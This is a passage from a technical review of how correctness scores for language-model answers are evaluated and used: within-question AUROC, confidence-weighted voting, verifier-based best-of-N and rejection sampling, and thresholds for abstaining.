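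Pooling several datasets causes the same problem on a larger scale. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026), which studies models that handle several kinds of input, doesn't use pooled AUROC as a main result because a score can increase it just by being higher on the easier parts of the benchmark.

#### Scores that keep some of their value

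Other signals lose less AUROC. *Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation* tested scores based on entropy, which measures how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are. On hard mathematics problems, scores that appeared to have an AUROC above 0.80 fell to between 0.60 and 0.75 when answers were compared only with other answers to the same problem.

Part of what remained came from a questionable evaluation practice, in which the evaluator looks at the labels before deciding whether high or low values indicate correctness. An AUROC of 0.3 is then reported as 0.7. When the direction was fixed in advance, the AUROC of the final token's entropy fell from 0.72–0.75 to 0.47–0.48, slightly worse than chance.

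One of the three trained detectors in the hallucination study had a noticeably larger drop in AUROC than the others on TruthfulQA when answers were compared only with other answers to the same question. On TyDiQA-GP, another set of questions, all three had similar pooled and within-question values. The size of the drop therefore depends on both the detector and the questions, and can't be calculated from the pooled AUROC.

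*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared right and wrong attempts only when their questions had the same difficulty score. Stated confidence still had an AUROC of 0.74, averaged over nine benchmarks and four models, which suggests that it can reflect more than how hard a question is. This isn't a within-question AUROC, however, because the two attempts in a pair could come from different questions.

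### Two ways to average over questions

Researchers have published two versions of within-question AUROC. Let *R<sub>q</sub>* and *W<sub>q</sub>* be the numbers of right and wrong answers to question *q*, and let *A<sub>q</sub>* be the AUROC computed from those answers alone. Taubenfeld and colleagues give every pair the same weight and call the result within-question discrimination (WQD). Zhou and colleagues give every question the same weight:

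$$\text{pair-weighted} = \frac{\sum_q R_q W_q A_q}{\sum_q R_q W_q}, \qquad \text{question-averaged} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_q A_q$$

Here *M* is the number of questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. Both versions leave out the other questions, where re-ranking can't change the result.

(Taubenfeld and colleagues' printed formula gives no credit for ties, so a constant score would get 0. But they treat 50% as the chance level, which suggests that their calculations counted ties as half.)

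The pair-weighted and question-averaged versions differ when a score ranks answers better or worse on evenly split questions than on lopsided ones. Suppose one question has five right and five wrong answers and an AUROC of 0.5, while another has nine right answers and one wrong answer and an AUROC of 1. The first gives 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the second gives only 9. The pair-weighted AUROC is (12.5 + 9)/34, or about 0.63, and the question-averaged AUROC is 0.75.

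Zhou and colleagues calculated both averages on the same answers. For their best score, the question-averaged value was 0.615 and the pair-weighted value was 0.583. For one of their models, Gemma 4 26B, the values were 0.568 and 0.498, so whether the score seemed to work at all depended on the choice of average. The gap means that the score did better on questions with an uneven split of right and wrong answers, which fits Bulut's finding that the signal was strongest where wrong answers were rare.

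The pair-weighted version is more relevant to an operator who picks between two sampled answers. The choice matters only when one answer is right and the other is wrong, which happens most often on questions where about half of the sampled answers are right.

### Weighted voting with four scores

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared several scores on a task that depends on sorting answers to the same question. Their variant of self-consistency, called confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), gives more confident answers more weight in the vote. It has three steps:

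- Sample *m* responses to the question, and get a confidence *c<sub>i</sub>* for each one from the model that wrote it.
- Turn each confidence into a weight proportional to exp(*c<sub>i</sub>*/*T*), where *T* is a constant chosen on held-out questions.
- Add up the weights for each distinct answer, and return the answer with the largest total.

When *T* is very large, all the weights are nearly equal and the method becomes an ordinary majority vote. When *T* is close to 0, it picks the answer from the single most confident response.

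Even a score that carries only modest information about which answers are right can improve a vote. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. An unweighted vote needs about 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. If the score gave each right answer twice the weight of each wrong one, fewer than 10 samples would be enough.

The experiments used nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 2 to 123 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH), a broad set of exam questions (MMLU-Pro) and a set of varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each model wrote 30 responses to each of about 17,000 questions, and the researchers repeatedly drew smaller sets of these responses to simulate votes of different sizes.

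They tried four scores. Two were the model's stated confidence, one as 0 or 1 and the other on a scale from 0 to 100. The third was the probability of the whole response, adjusted for length. The last was P(True), the probability of the token "1" when the model rated its response 0 or 1. In the table, CISC used ten responses, and "samples saved" is how many fewer that is than an ordinary vote needed for the same accuracy. They calculated ECE and the Brier score after temperature scaling.

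| Score | Samples saved | WQD | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 46% | 62.3% | 0.030 | 0.182 |
| Response probability | 31% | 59.0% | 0.090 | 0.192 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 30% | 56.1% | 0.046 | 0.173 |
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 10% | 52.2% | 0.005 | 0.187 |

The best-calibrated score saved the fewest samples. It can take only two values, so it must give many answers to the same question equal scores. P(True) saved the most samples. An ordinary vote needed an average of 18.6 responses to match CISC using P(True) with ten. The score with the best Brier score saved the third most.

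Calibration wasn't harmful in itself, since P(True) had the second-best ECE. But ECE and the Brier score didn't predict which score would work, whereas WQD ranked all four scores correctly. With only four scores, however, a meaningless measure would get the order right by chance one time in 24. Taubenfeld and colleagues also left pooled AUROC out of this comparison, so the experiment shows that within-question discrimination is informative, but it doesn't show that pooled AUROC would have picked the wrong score.

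With ten responses each, CISC with P(True) was only 1.1% more accurate than an ordinary vote in relative terms, which would raise a model's accuracy from 70% to about 70.8%. Most of the benefit is in reduced computation, because asking for the confidence adds only about 20 input tokens and one output token to a response that typically has hundreds.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also asked two doctoral students to look for signs of poor reasoning in 90 responses. The students didn't know the model's confidence or whether the answer was right. They found such signs in 67% of the responses with low confidence relative to others for the same question, and in 33% of those with high relative confidence. The confidence scores therefore reflected differences between responses to the same question as well as the question's difficulty.

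### Token certainty in reasoning models

The models in those experiments wrote fairly short explanations. Zhou and colleagues studied five newer open-weight models that reason at length before answering, using 512 responses to each question. The questions were 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

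They compared four measures of how certain the model was about each token. Maximum log-probability is the log-probability of the most likely next token. Negative entropy measures how concentrated the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens are. Self-certainty is the average negative log-probability of those 20 tokens, which is high when most of them are very unlikely. The logit gap is the difference between the logits of the most likely token and the twentieth most likely. A response's score on each measure is the average over its tokens.

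The table splits the right-wrong pairs by whether both answers are to the same question. Each value is an average over the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the same-question column is pair-weighted.

| Measure | Same question | Different questions | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |
| Self-certainty | 0.584 | 0.799 | 0.797 |
| Negative entropy | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.707 |
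| Maximum log-probability | 0.507 | 0.699 | 0.697 |

On average, 99.05% of the pairs were between different questions, so the pooled values almost equal those in the previous column. The pooled AUROC of 0.70 for maximum log-probability therefore does not show that this score was close to guessing within questions. The scores did better between questions than within them in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure.

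Part of the difference comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which are easy to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues checked this with a second measure, the chance that the question with the higher share of right answers also has the higher average score. For the logit gap, this was 0.740 over all questions, but only 0.666 over the questions with both right and wrong answers. The within-question AUROC, averaged over questions, was 0.615, and the confidence interval for the difference between 0.666 and 0.615 included zero. On these questions, the logit gap may separate easier from harder questions only slightly better than it separates right from wrong answers. An abstaining system would still benefit from using it to identify the very easy and very hard questions.

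#### Where each signal sits in the response

Zhou and colleagues then calculated the logit gap from different parts of each response. The middle column shows how well the gap ranked questions by the model's share of right answers, and the last column is averaged over questions.

| Tokens used | Ranking of questions | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 0.723 | 0.500 |
| Last 1,000 | 0.731 | 0.626 |
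| Whole response | 0.740 | 0.615 |

The first 1,000 tokens were nearly as good as the whole response for recognizing easy questions, but no better than chance for choosing between answers. This agrees with Bulut's result for probes early in the response. The signal for choosing between answers was stronger near the end, where the model settles on a solution. Removing the tokens of the final answer left the AUROC at 0.628, so the signal didn't depend on them.

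The advantage of the last 1,000 tokens over the whole response was small and appeared in only 9 of the 15 combinations. It was larger, about 0.06, and more consistent for negative entropy and maximum log-probability.

#### Using early tokens to sample and late tokens to vote

Based on these results, Zhou and colleagues built a sampling method called Target-Aligned Certainty Scaling (TACS). It generates responses until 32 of them have an average logit gap above a threshold in their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has generated 256. Questions that look hard therefore get more samples. TACS then takes a weighted vote over the responses. Each response's weight is its rank by the logit gap over its last 500 tokens, with 1 for the least certain. The researchers chose a threshold for each model on a separate set of problems, and simulated the method on stored responses.

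| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 256 responses | 78.71% | 100% |
| Majority vote, 32 responses | 78.27% | 12.5% |
| Early allocation, majority vote | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| Early allocation, late-weighted vote (TACS) | 79.54% | 17.6% |
| Late-weighted vote, 256 responses | 79.71% | 100% |

TACS was more accurate than a majority vote over 256 responses and used 17.6% of the tokens. But most of the reduction in tokens comes from generating fewer responses, since an ordinary vote over 32 was nearly as accurate and used even fewer tokens. Compared with that vote, early allocation added 0.17 percentage points of accuracy and used about 40% more tokens. Weighting the votes added another 1.10 points without using more tokens. Testing a late-weighted vote over 32 ordinary responses would show whether early allocation is worth the extra tokens.

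The benefit of weighting the votes also varied between models, in roughly the same order as their within-question AUROC:

| Model | Within-question AUROC, last 1,000 tokens | Pooled AUROC, whole response | Gain from weighting votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.683 | 0.866 | 1.37 points |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.675 | 0.836 | 2.58 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.652 | 0.846 | 1.07 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.584 | 0.684 | 0.50 points |
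| Gemma 4 26B | 0.533 | 0.763 | −0.01 points |

Gemma 4 26B had a higher pooled AUROC than GPT-OSS-20B but gained nothing. Five models are too few to draw a firm conclusion from, and Gemma 4 26B already answered 91% of questions correctly, which left less room for improvement. Still, we would expect this pattern if only comparisons within questions matter.

### What within-question AUROC leaves out

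AUROC suits re-ranking only when it compares answers to the same question, so an evaluator needs several answers to each question, each marked right or wrong. Even when this within-question AUROC is above 0.5, returning the highest-scoring answer may not be the best way to use the score.

In both sets of experiments, choosing the response with the highest score was less accurate than taking a majority vote. Taubenfeld and colleagues returned the response with the highest P(True) out of ten. Accuracy was 4.5% lower in relative terms than with a majority vote over the same ten responses, and about the same as with a majority vote over five. Zhou and colleagues chose the response with the highest self-certainty out of 256, which gave an accuracy of 73.85%, compared with 78.71% for a majority vote. Using the same self-certainty scores to weight the votes gave 79.63%.

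These scores are weak at ranking answers to the same question. With a within-question AUROC of 0.6, a wrong answer scores higher than a right one 40% of the time, and choosing the highest-scoring answer fails if even one wrong answer outscores all the right ones. A weighted vote uses both the score and how often each answer appears.

Voting can also choose a wrong answer when the score ranks the right one highest. Zhou and colleagues describe a question with five responses, four of which give the same wrong answer. If the right response scores 2 and the wrong ones score 1 each, the within-question AUROC is 1 and re-ranking would return the right answer. But in a vote weighted by score, the wrong answer wins 4 to 2.

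Unlike re-ranking, a weighted vote depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. Without the exponential weights in the second step of CISC, P(True) saved 32% of samples instead of 46%. With stated confidence from 0 to 100, CISC saved 30% when *T* was tuned, but it did slightly worse than an ordinary vote when *T* = 1, because small differences in confidence became huge differences in weight. None of these changes affected the order of the answers to any question, so they did not change WQD.

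WQD also doesn't show how much a score will help on different kinds of questions. Averaging Taubenfeld and colleagues' results for P(True) over the nine models gives:

| Questions | WQD | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.7% | 53% |
| MATH | 64.2% | 34% |
| MMLU-Pro | 59.7% | 47% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.4% | 47% |

P(True) sorted answers better on MATH than on BIG-Bench Hard but saved fewer samples on MATH. The number saved also depends on how quickly an ordinary vote improves with more samples, which varies with how often the model produces the right answer and whether its wrong answers agree.

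## How much can re-ranking gain, and what limits it?

With two candidates, within-question AUROC fixes the gain from re-ranking exactly. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*. A system samples two independent candidates and returns the one with the higher correctness estimate. Both candidates are right with probability *p*². Exactly one is right with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the system then picks the right one with probability *A*, the AUROC for that question. Adding the two cases gives

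$$P(\text{right}) = p^2 + 2p(1-p)A$$

At *p* = 0.5, an AUROC of 0.5 gives 50% accuracy, 0.7 gives 60% and 0.9 gives 70%. Even a perfect ranking would reach only 75%, because both candidates are wrong a quarter of the time.

A single sample is right with probability *p*, so the gain is *p*(1 − *p*)(2*A* − 1). It disappears when the model always or never gets the question right. To average the gain over many questions, let *A* be the pair-weighted within-question AUROC, *a* the model's overall accuracy and Var(*p*) the variance of *p* across questions. Then

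$$\text{average gain} = (2A-1)\,\bigl[a(1-a) - \text{Var}(p)\bigr]$$

For a model with 70% accuracy and a score with an AUROC of 0.8, the gain from re-ranking depends on how the model's accuracy is spread across questions. If the model has a 70% chance of being right on every question, picking the better-scored of two candidates adds 12.6 points. If it is always right on half the questions and has a 40% chance on the other half, the same score adds only 7.2 points, because both candidates are already correct on the easy half.

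The formula also explains why gains from re-ranking two candidates tend to be small in practice. Taubenfeld and colleagues measured a within-question AUROC of about 0.62 for P(True). A score of that quality can raise accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, and it reaches that limit only if the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly.

### Why the top of the ranking matters most

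With more candidates, AUROC no longer settles the result. Recall Predictor A, which gives 60% of the right answers a high score that no wrong answer gets, and Predictor B, which gives 60% of the wrong answers a low score that no right answer gets. Both have an AUROC of 0.8. If they score candidates for a single question with *p* = 0.7, and the system breaks ties at random, the chances of returning a right answer are:

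| Candidates | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 85.3% |
| 8 | 99.3% | 85.4% |
| Unlimited | approaches 100% | 85.4% |

With A, the system needs only one candidate from the high-scoring group, and drawing more samples makes getting one almost certain. B's high-scoring group contains 12 wrong answers for every 70 right ones. Once the system has a candidate from that group, more samples don't help, because it still has to pick from the group at random.

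Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derived the accuracy of best-of-N for any score. Let *t*(*f*) be the height of the ROC curve at a false-positive rate of *f*. Then

$$P_N = 1 - (1-p)\,N\int_0^1 \psi(f)^{N-1}\,df, \qquad \psi(f) = (1-p)(1-f) + p\,(1-t(f))$$

Here ψ(*f*) is the share of candidates that score below the threshold at that point on the curve. The term after the minus sign is the chance that a wrong candidate wins, which happens when any one of the *N* candidates is wrong and scores higher than all the other *N* − 1.

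For *N* = 2, the integral depends only on the area under the ROC curve, and the formula reduces to the two-candidate one. For large *N*, raising ψ to a high power makes it negligible except where ψ is close to 1, near the bottom left corner of the ROC plot. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the highest-scoring 5% of the model's answers 96% of the time, so how the score orders the other 95% hardly matters.

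The limit for unlimited samples depends on the slope of the ROC curve at that corner. The slope *k* is how many times more likely a right answer is than a wrong one to get one of the very highest scores. Dorner and colleagues proved that accuracy then approaches

$$\lim_{N\to\infty} P_N = \frac{kp}{kp + (1-p)}$$

B's slope is 1/0.4 = 2.5, so its limit is 1.75/2.05, or 85.4%. A's curve starts with a vertical rise, so its limit is 100%. The initial slope needed to reach 95% with unlimited samples rises sharply as questions get harder, from about 8 at *p* = 0.7 to 44 at *p* = 0.3 and 171 at *p* = 0.1.

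Sampling more candidates can make a system less accurate. For example, a score that ranks 1% of the wrong answers first, then all the right answers, then the remaining wrong ones has an AUROC of 0.99. With *p* = 0.5, accuracy peaks at about 96% with seven candidates, but falls to 61% with 100 and below 1% with 1,000, because that many candidates almost certainly include one of the top-scoring wrong answers. Dorner and colleagues proved that accuracy can't fall as candidates are added if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right.

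### Verifiers that accept or reject

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to score sampled solutions to grade-school math problems, then returned the highest-scoring solution. Re-ranking researchers still call a correctness predictor a verifier. Some verifiers, such as unit tests for code, only accept or reject a candidate.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a system that samples *N* candidates and returns a random one of those the verifier accepts. Suppose the verifier accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. A random candidate is both right and accepted with probability *tp*, and accepted at all with probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). At least one of the *N* candidates passes with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*, and an accepted candidate is right with probability *tp*/*s*.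 If the system counts as wrong when nothing passes, then

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{tp}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

For *p* = 0.3, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, *tp* is 0.27 and *s* is 0.41:

| Candidates | Chance of returning a right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0% |
| 2 | 42.9% |
| 5 | 61.1% |
| 10 | 65.5% |
| Unlimited | 65.9% |

Most of the gain from re-ranking comes from the first five candidates. The ceiling is 66%, the share of accepted answers that are right, and sampling more candidates doesn't change that share.

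With a single candidate, the verifier lowers accuracy from 30% to 27% because it rejects some right answers and the system has nothing else to return. Iyengar found a larger loss with an AI agent that fixes real software bugs from SWE-Bench Verified. With one attempt per bug, discarding fixes that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. A method that chose thresholds from trial data used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

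#### False acceptances and missed right answers

An accept-or-reject verdict has an AUROC of (1 + *t* − *f*)/2, which is 0.85 in the example. An engineer could raise this to 0.90 by making the verifier accept every right answer (*t* = 1) or by halving its false acceptances (*f* = 0.1). The first change raises the ceiling from 66% to 68%, and the second raises it to 79%. When the system can sample many candidates, rejecting some right answers does little harm because later samples will include more, but further sampling doesn't protect against wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

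*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) uses external tools to reduce false acceptances. A small language model writes code to check the calculations in each candidate, the system discards candidates that fail, and a second verifier scores the rest. Kang and colleagues proved, for a simplified case where half the candidates are right, that rejecting more wrong answers always raises the accuracy of best-of-N with two or more candidates. On MATH, re-ranking with this method made the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

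### Stopping at the first acceptable answer

Best-of-N always generates *N* candidates, even if the first is excellent. Rejection sampling generates one at a time and returns the first whose score passes a threshold. It needs 1/*s* candidates on average, where *s* is the share of candidates that pass, and its accuracy is the share of accepted answers that are right. In the example, that is 66% with an average of 2.4 candidates. Best-of-3 with the same verdicts would sometimes find no candidate that passes. Even if it then returned a rejected one at random, it would be right only 53% of the time overall.

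Dorner and colleagues proved that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N when the ROC curve is concave and both methods generate the same average number of candidates. The advantage disappears as that number grows, because both methods approach the same accuracy. Rejection sampling is also harder to run in parallel, and the operator controls how much compute it uses only indirectly, through the threshold. If the model can never answer a question correctly and the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers, rejection sampling generates five candidates on average and then returns a wrong one.

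To test the theory, Dorner and colleagues took a few questions from GSM8K and generated 1,000 answers to each. Qwen3 and Llama models scored the answers from 0 to 10 after reasoning about them. The formulas predicted the accuracy of both methods closely. But the ROC curves and the simulated results came from the same 1,000 answers per question, so the experiment mainly checked the formulas rather than testing predictions on new data.

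On the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model generating the answers, rejection sampling did better than best-of-N when there were few candidates, but best-of-N caught up as the number grew. The theory covers only one question at a time, and this result shows that the pattern can also hold for averages over many questions.

#### Can a small trial predict the result of a large one?

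Testing a verifier with a few candidates may not show how well it will perform with more. On GSM8K, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy when the system used few candidates, but differed clearly when it used more. On one question, different verifiers performed almost equally with up to three candidates and then diverged.

Dorner and colleagues proved that extrapolating best-of-N accuracy to more candidates can fail completely. For any best-of-N results up to a given number of candidates, there is a score that matches them as closely as we like and approaches 100% accuracy as candidates are added, and another that matches them as closely but approaches 0%. Accuracy with few candidates depends mostly on the middle and right of the ROC curve, while accuracy with many depends on its bottom left corner. If the curve is concave, accuracy can't fall as candidates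 are added, but we still can't tell from results with few candidates how high it will go.

Stronger assumptions about the verifier make it possible to forecast accuracy at larger sample counts. Iyengar fitted the accept-or-reject formula to 32 samples per problem and predicted accuracy for up to 8,192 samples. The average error was 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for a standard curve fitted to the early results. But the verifier was simulated, with errors of the kind the formula assumes. When the system picked the highest-scoring bug fix from up to 16 attempts, the standard curve did better, with an average error of 1.6 points against 3.3 for the formula.

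#### A limit on how far selection may go

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, consider a system that may only depart from the model's own distribution of answers by a limited amount. They argue that an ideal without such a limit could demand answers that the model can't realistically generate. They compare each sampling method with the best one the limit allows, and find three stages as the limit loosens:

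- At first, the shortfall grows, because the ideal method improves faster than one that relies on an imperfect verifier.
- The ideal then stops improving, and a good enough verifier can reduce the shortfall.
- Finally, the shortfall stays constant, and loosening the limit further has no effect.

For rejection sampling with a loose limit, their formula for the shortfall is

$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{p\,(t-f)}{s}\right)$$

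In the earlier example, the shortfall is 34%, which matches the 66% ceiling. The difference *t* − *f*, known as Youden's index, is 0.8 for both improved verifiers, but their shortfalls are 32% and 21%. The ceiling can't be predicted from the index alone, for the same reason that it can't be predicted from AUROC. The shortfall also depends on *s*, the share of candidates that pass.

Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that plain rejection sampling exceeds a tight limit on how far the answers can shift, and propose versions that sometimes accept a candidate the verifier rejected. They conclude that methods based on rejection sampling suit tight limits and best-of-N suits loose ones. This is consistent with the findings of Dorner and colleagues, who compared the methods at equal compute and set no such limit.

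### When the right answer is there but the system misses it

Iyengar measured how far selection can fall short using 128 MATH problems and thousands of answers to each from Llama 3 8B. For 98% of the problems, at least one answer was right, but a majority vote chose a right answer only about 43% of the time. On average, 27% of the model's answers to a problem were right.

The 27% figure is an average over problems that vary in difficulty. Ten attempts included a right answer only 61% of the time, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. If it had a 27% chance on every problem, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. Adding a second model has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar estimated that combining Llama 3 8B with Gemma 7B would add 5 points if their failures were independent, but it added only 1.6.

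Verifiers share errors too. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500. At least six of the eight accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. A majority verdict from nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, therefore did little to remove them:

| Questions | Calls | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 | 93.1% | 50.7% |
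| MATH-500 | 9 | 95.5% | 53.4% |

False acceptances rose by 5% and true acceptances by 3%, so the extra calls slightly reduced the share of accepted answers that were right. With up to 64 candidates, final accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On the science questions in GPQA, nine calls cut false acceptances by a quarter and increased true acceptances by 7%. This added 1.2 points of accuracy with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64.

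The best verifier also varied with the questions. Choosing answers with a score that combined several verifiers gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, the same combined score gave about 43% accuracy, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call.

A better answering model may produce errors that are harder to catch. On a set of short programming tasks, 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed the standard tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Across 17 models, this share was almost perfectly correlated with accuracy. An operator who upgrades the answering model therefore can't assume that *f* will stay the same.

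#### What a probe adds to obvious clues

A verifier can also pick many right answers using features that a much simpler method would catch. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested a probe on the hidden states of Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. The model wrote four answers to each artificial logic question, and the probe chose one.

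On the 39 test questions with both right and wrong answers, the probe chose a right answer 34 times, compared with the 23.0 expected from random choice. But a selector that used only surface features, and not the hidden states, did so 35 times. These features included the answer's length, whether it had a final-answer line and whether it had reached the token limit. For 34 of the 39 questions, at least one answer was unreadable, usually because the model had run out of tokens. For 26 of those 34, every readable answer was right, so avoiding the unreadable ones guaranteed a right choice.

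Kirin then repeated the test after sampling until every question had four readable answers, without checking which ones were right:

| Test | Questions with a choice | Random choice | Surface features | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 39 | 23.0 | 35 | 34 |
| Readable answers only | 32 | 20.7 | 24 | 27 |

With the unreadable answers excluded, the probe achieved 56% of the possible improvement over random choice, and surface features (word count and format) achieved 29%. On these 32 questions, the probe's lead of 9 percentage points has a confidence interval from −6 to 25. The test shows that the probe is better than chance, but not that it is better than surface features.

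Results from the same model also show that a better-than-random selector can be far from perfect. On 180 harder logic questions, at least one of six samples was right 83.3% of the time, but using the probe to choose from four finished answers gave an accuracy of only 42.2%.

### Picking the top answer or taking a weighted vote

All these selectors return a single high-scoring candidate. If several candidates can have the same final answer, the system can instead add up their scores and choose the answer with the highest total. But as the previous section's example showed, four matching wrong answers can have a higher total than one right answer that scores higher than each of them.

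Voting can also exceed the accuracy limit on a single pick. In the accept-or-reject example, 27% of all candidates are right and accepted, and 14% are wrong and accepted, so a random accepted candidate is right only 66% of the time. But because right answers are the largest group among accepted candidates, a vote among those candidates becomes more reliable as the sample grows. Even if all the wrong answers agree, the vote is right about 64% of the time with 5 sampled candidates, 85% with 25 and 98% with 100.

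The same method could fail completely on a different question. If the verifier accepted a common wrong answer so often that it outnumbered the right one, more samples would make the vote more likely to be wrong, while picking a random accepted candidate would still be right some of the time. With unlimited samples, a weighted vote chooses the answer with the highest frequency times average weight, whereas picking the top candidate depends only on the highest-scoring responses. A vote also requires answers that can be matched, such as numbers, so it is harder to apply to essays or computer programs.

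Voting beat picking the top answer in the studies by Taubenfeld and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) had mixed results in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*. They used five sets of mathematics problems and sampled up to 64 solutions per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They tested two verifiers, a small probe on that model's hidden states and a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge mathematical reasoning.

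Weighted voting reduced accuracy with the larger verifier on all five sets, and with the probe on the two hardest. Unweighted majority voting had the lowest accuracy on every set. In one problem, only one of 16 solutions was right. The probe gave it the highest score, but it lost the weighted vote because no other solution had the same answer.

These results fit the arithmetic. Voting helps when the right answer is common and the scores are weak, as they were when models rated their own answers in the earlier studies. When the right answer is rare and a stronger verifier can recognize it, counting votes adds misleading information. None of the studies varied verifier strength and the frequency of right answers separately, so this explanation is untested.

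### Scoring the candidates together

A weighted vote combines scores and agreement by a fixed rule. Kim and colleagues instead trained a verifier to learn how to combine them. Their multi-sequence verifier (MSV) takes the hidden states for the final answers of all the candidates and scores every candidate in light of the others. It has a single transformer layer, the basic building block of a language model, which can compare:

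- all the candidates with each other;
- only candidates whose answers match;
- only the tokens within one candidate.

The verifier also receives the share of candidates that agree with each answer. It then averages its raw scores over matching answers, since these are either all right or all wrong. The system returns the answer with the highest score.

On AMC12, a set of US high-school competition problems, choosing from 64 candidates with MSV was 58.7% accurate. The other methods averaged 51.3%, and the best of them, the 7-billion-parameter verifier, reached 55.2%. MSV's advantage was clear and consistent only with 16 or more candidates.

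Kim and colleagues trained the same verifier on one candidate at a time to test whether the advantage came from comparing candidates or just from the extra layer. This version predicted correctness no better than the small probe, so the advantage seems to come from the information from the other candidates. MSV also improved selection for three other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

MSV depends less than weighted voting on recognizing which answers match. Kim and colleagues tested this on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, by replacing the usual algebra software with worse ways of matching answers:

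| How the system matched answers | Correct matching decisions | Probe with weighted vote | MSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra software (the reference) | 100% | 32.1% | 34.8% |
| Similarity of the text | 89.4% | 30.1% | 34.4% |
| Random | 46.7% | 24.6% | 33.6% |

With random matching, the weighted vote was about as accurate as a single sample, but MSV lost little more than a point. MSV was retrained for each matching method, so it could learn to ignore the unreliable ones, which weighted voting could not do.

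MSV needs access to the model's hidden states, so it doesn't work with commercial systems that don't expose them. Its computation grows with the square of the number of candidates, but the layer is small enough to score 16 solutions in 0.006 seconds, compared with about 130 seconds for a method that asks a language model to read all 16 and choose the best. All the tests used mathematics problems and models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so it isn't clear how much comparing candidates would help when a model makes fewer mistakes or when its answers are hard to match.

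## When does calibration matter after all?

Even a score that ranks answers perfectly doesn't tell a system where to stop answering. That depends on what right and wrong answers are worth. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, showing it earns an average of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points. This is at least 0 when

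$$p \ge \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining earns 0. The system should then answer when the probability of being right is at least 0.75. If a predictor gives a score of 0.9 to answers that are right only 70% of the time, the operator expects each of them to earn 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points, but they lose an average of 0.2 points (0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2). This mistake doesn't affect AUROC, because correcting the score would leave the ranking unchanged.

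Abstaining may also have a cost, such as the time of the person who takes over the question. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, give a formula that covers this case. Let *G*<sub>show</sub> be the number of points gained by showing a right answer instead of withholding it, and *G*<sub>hold</sub> the number gained by withholding a wrong answer instead of showing it. The threshold is then

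$$\tau = \frac{G_{\text{hold}}}{G_{\text{show}} + G_{\text{hold}}}$$

If passing a question to a person loses 0.2 points, *G*<sub>show</sub> is 1.2 and *G*<sub>hold</sub> is 2.8, so the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.70.

### Choosing the threshold on labelled answers

An operator with labelled answers can find a good threshold without a calibrated score, by trying each one and adding up the points. For the 100-question example from the first section, the totals are:

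| Threshold | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Points if an error costs 1 | Points if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36 | 4 | 32 | 24 |
| 0.75 | 62 | 18 | 44 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 70 | 30 | 40 | −20 |

When an error loses 3 points, the best threshold is 0.95. An operator who treated the scores as probabilities of being correct would set it at 0.75 and get 8 points instead of 24.

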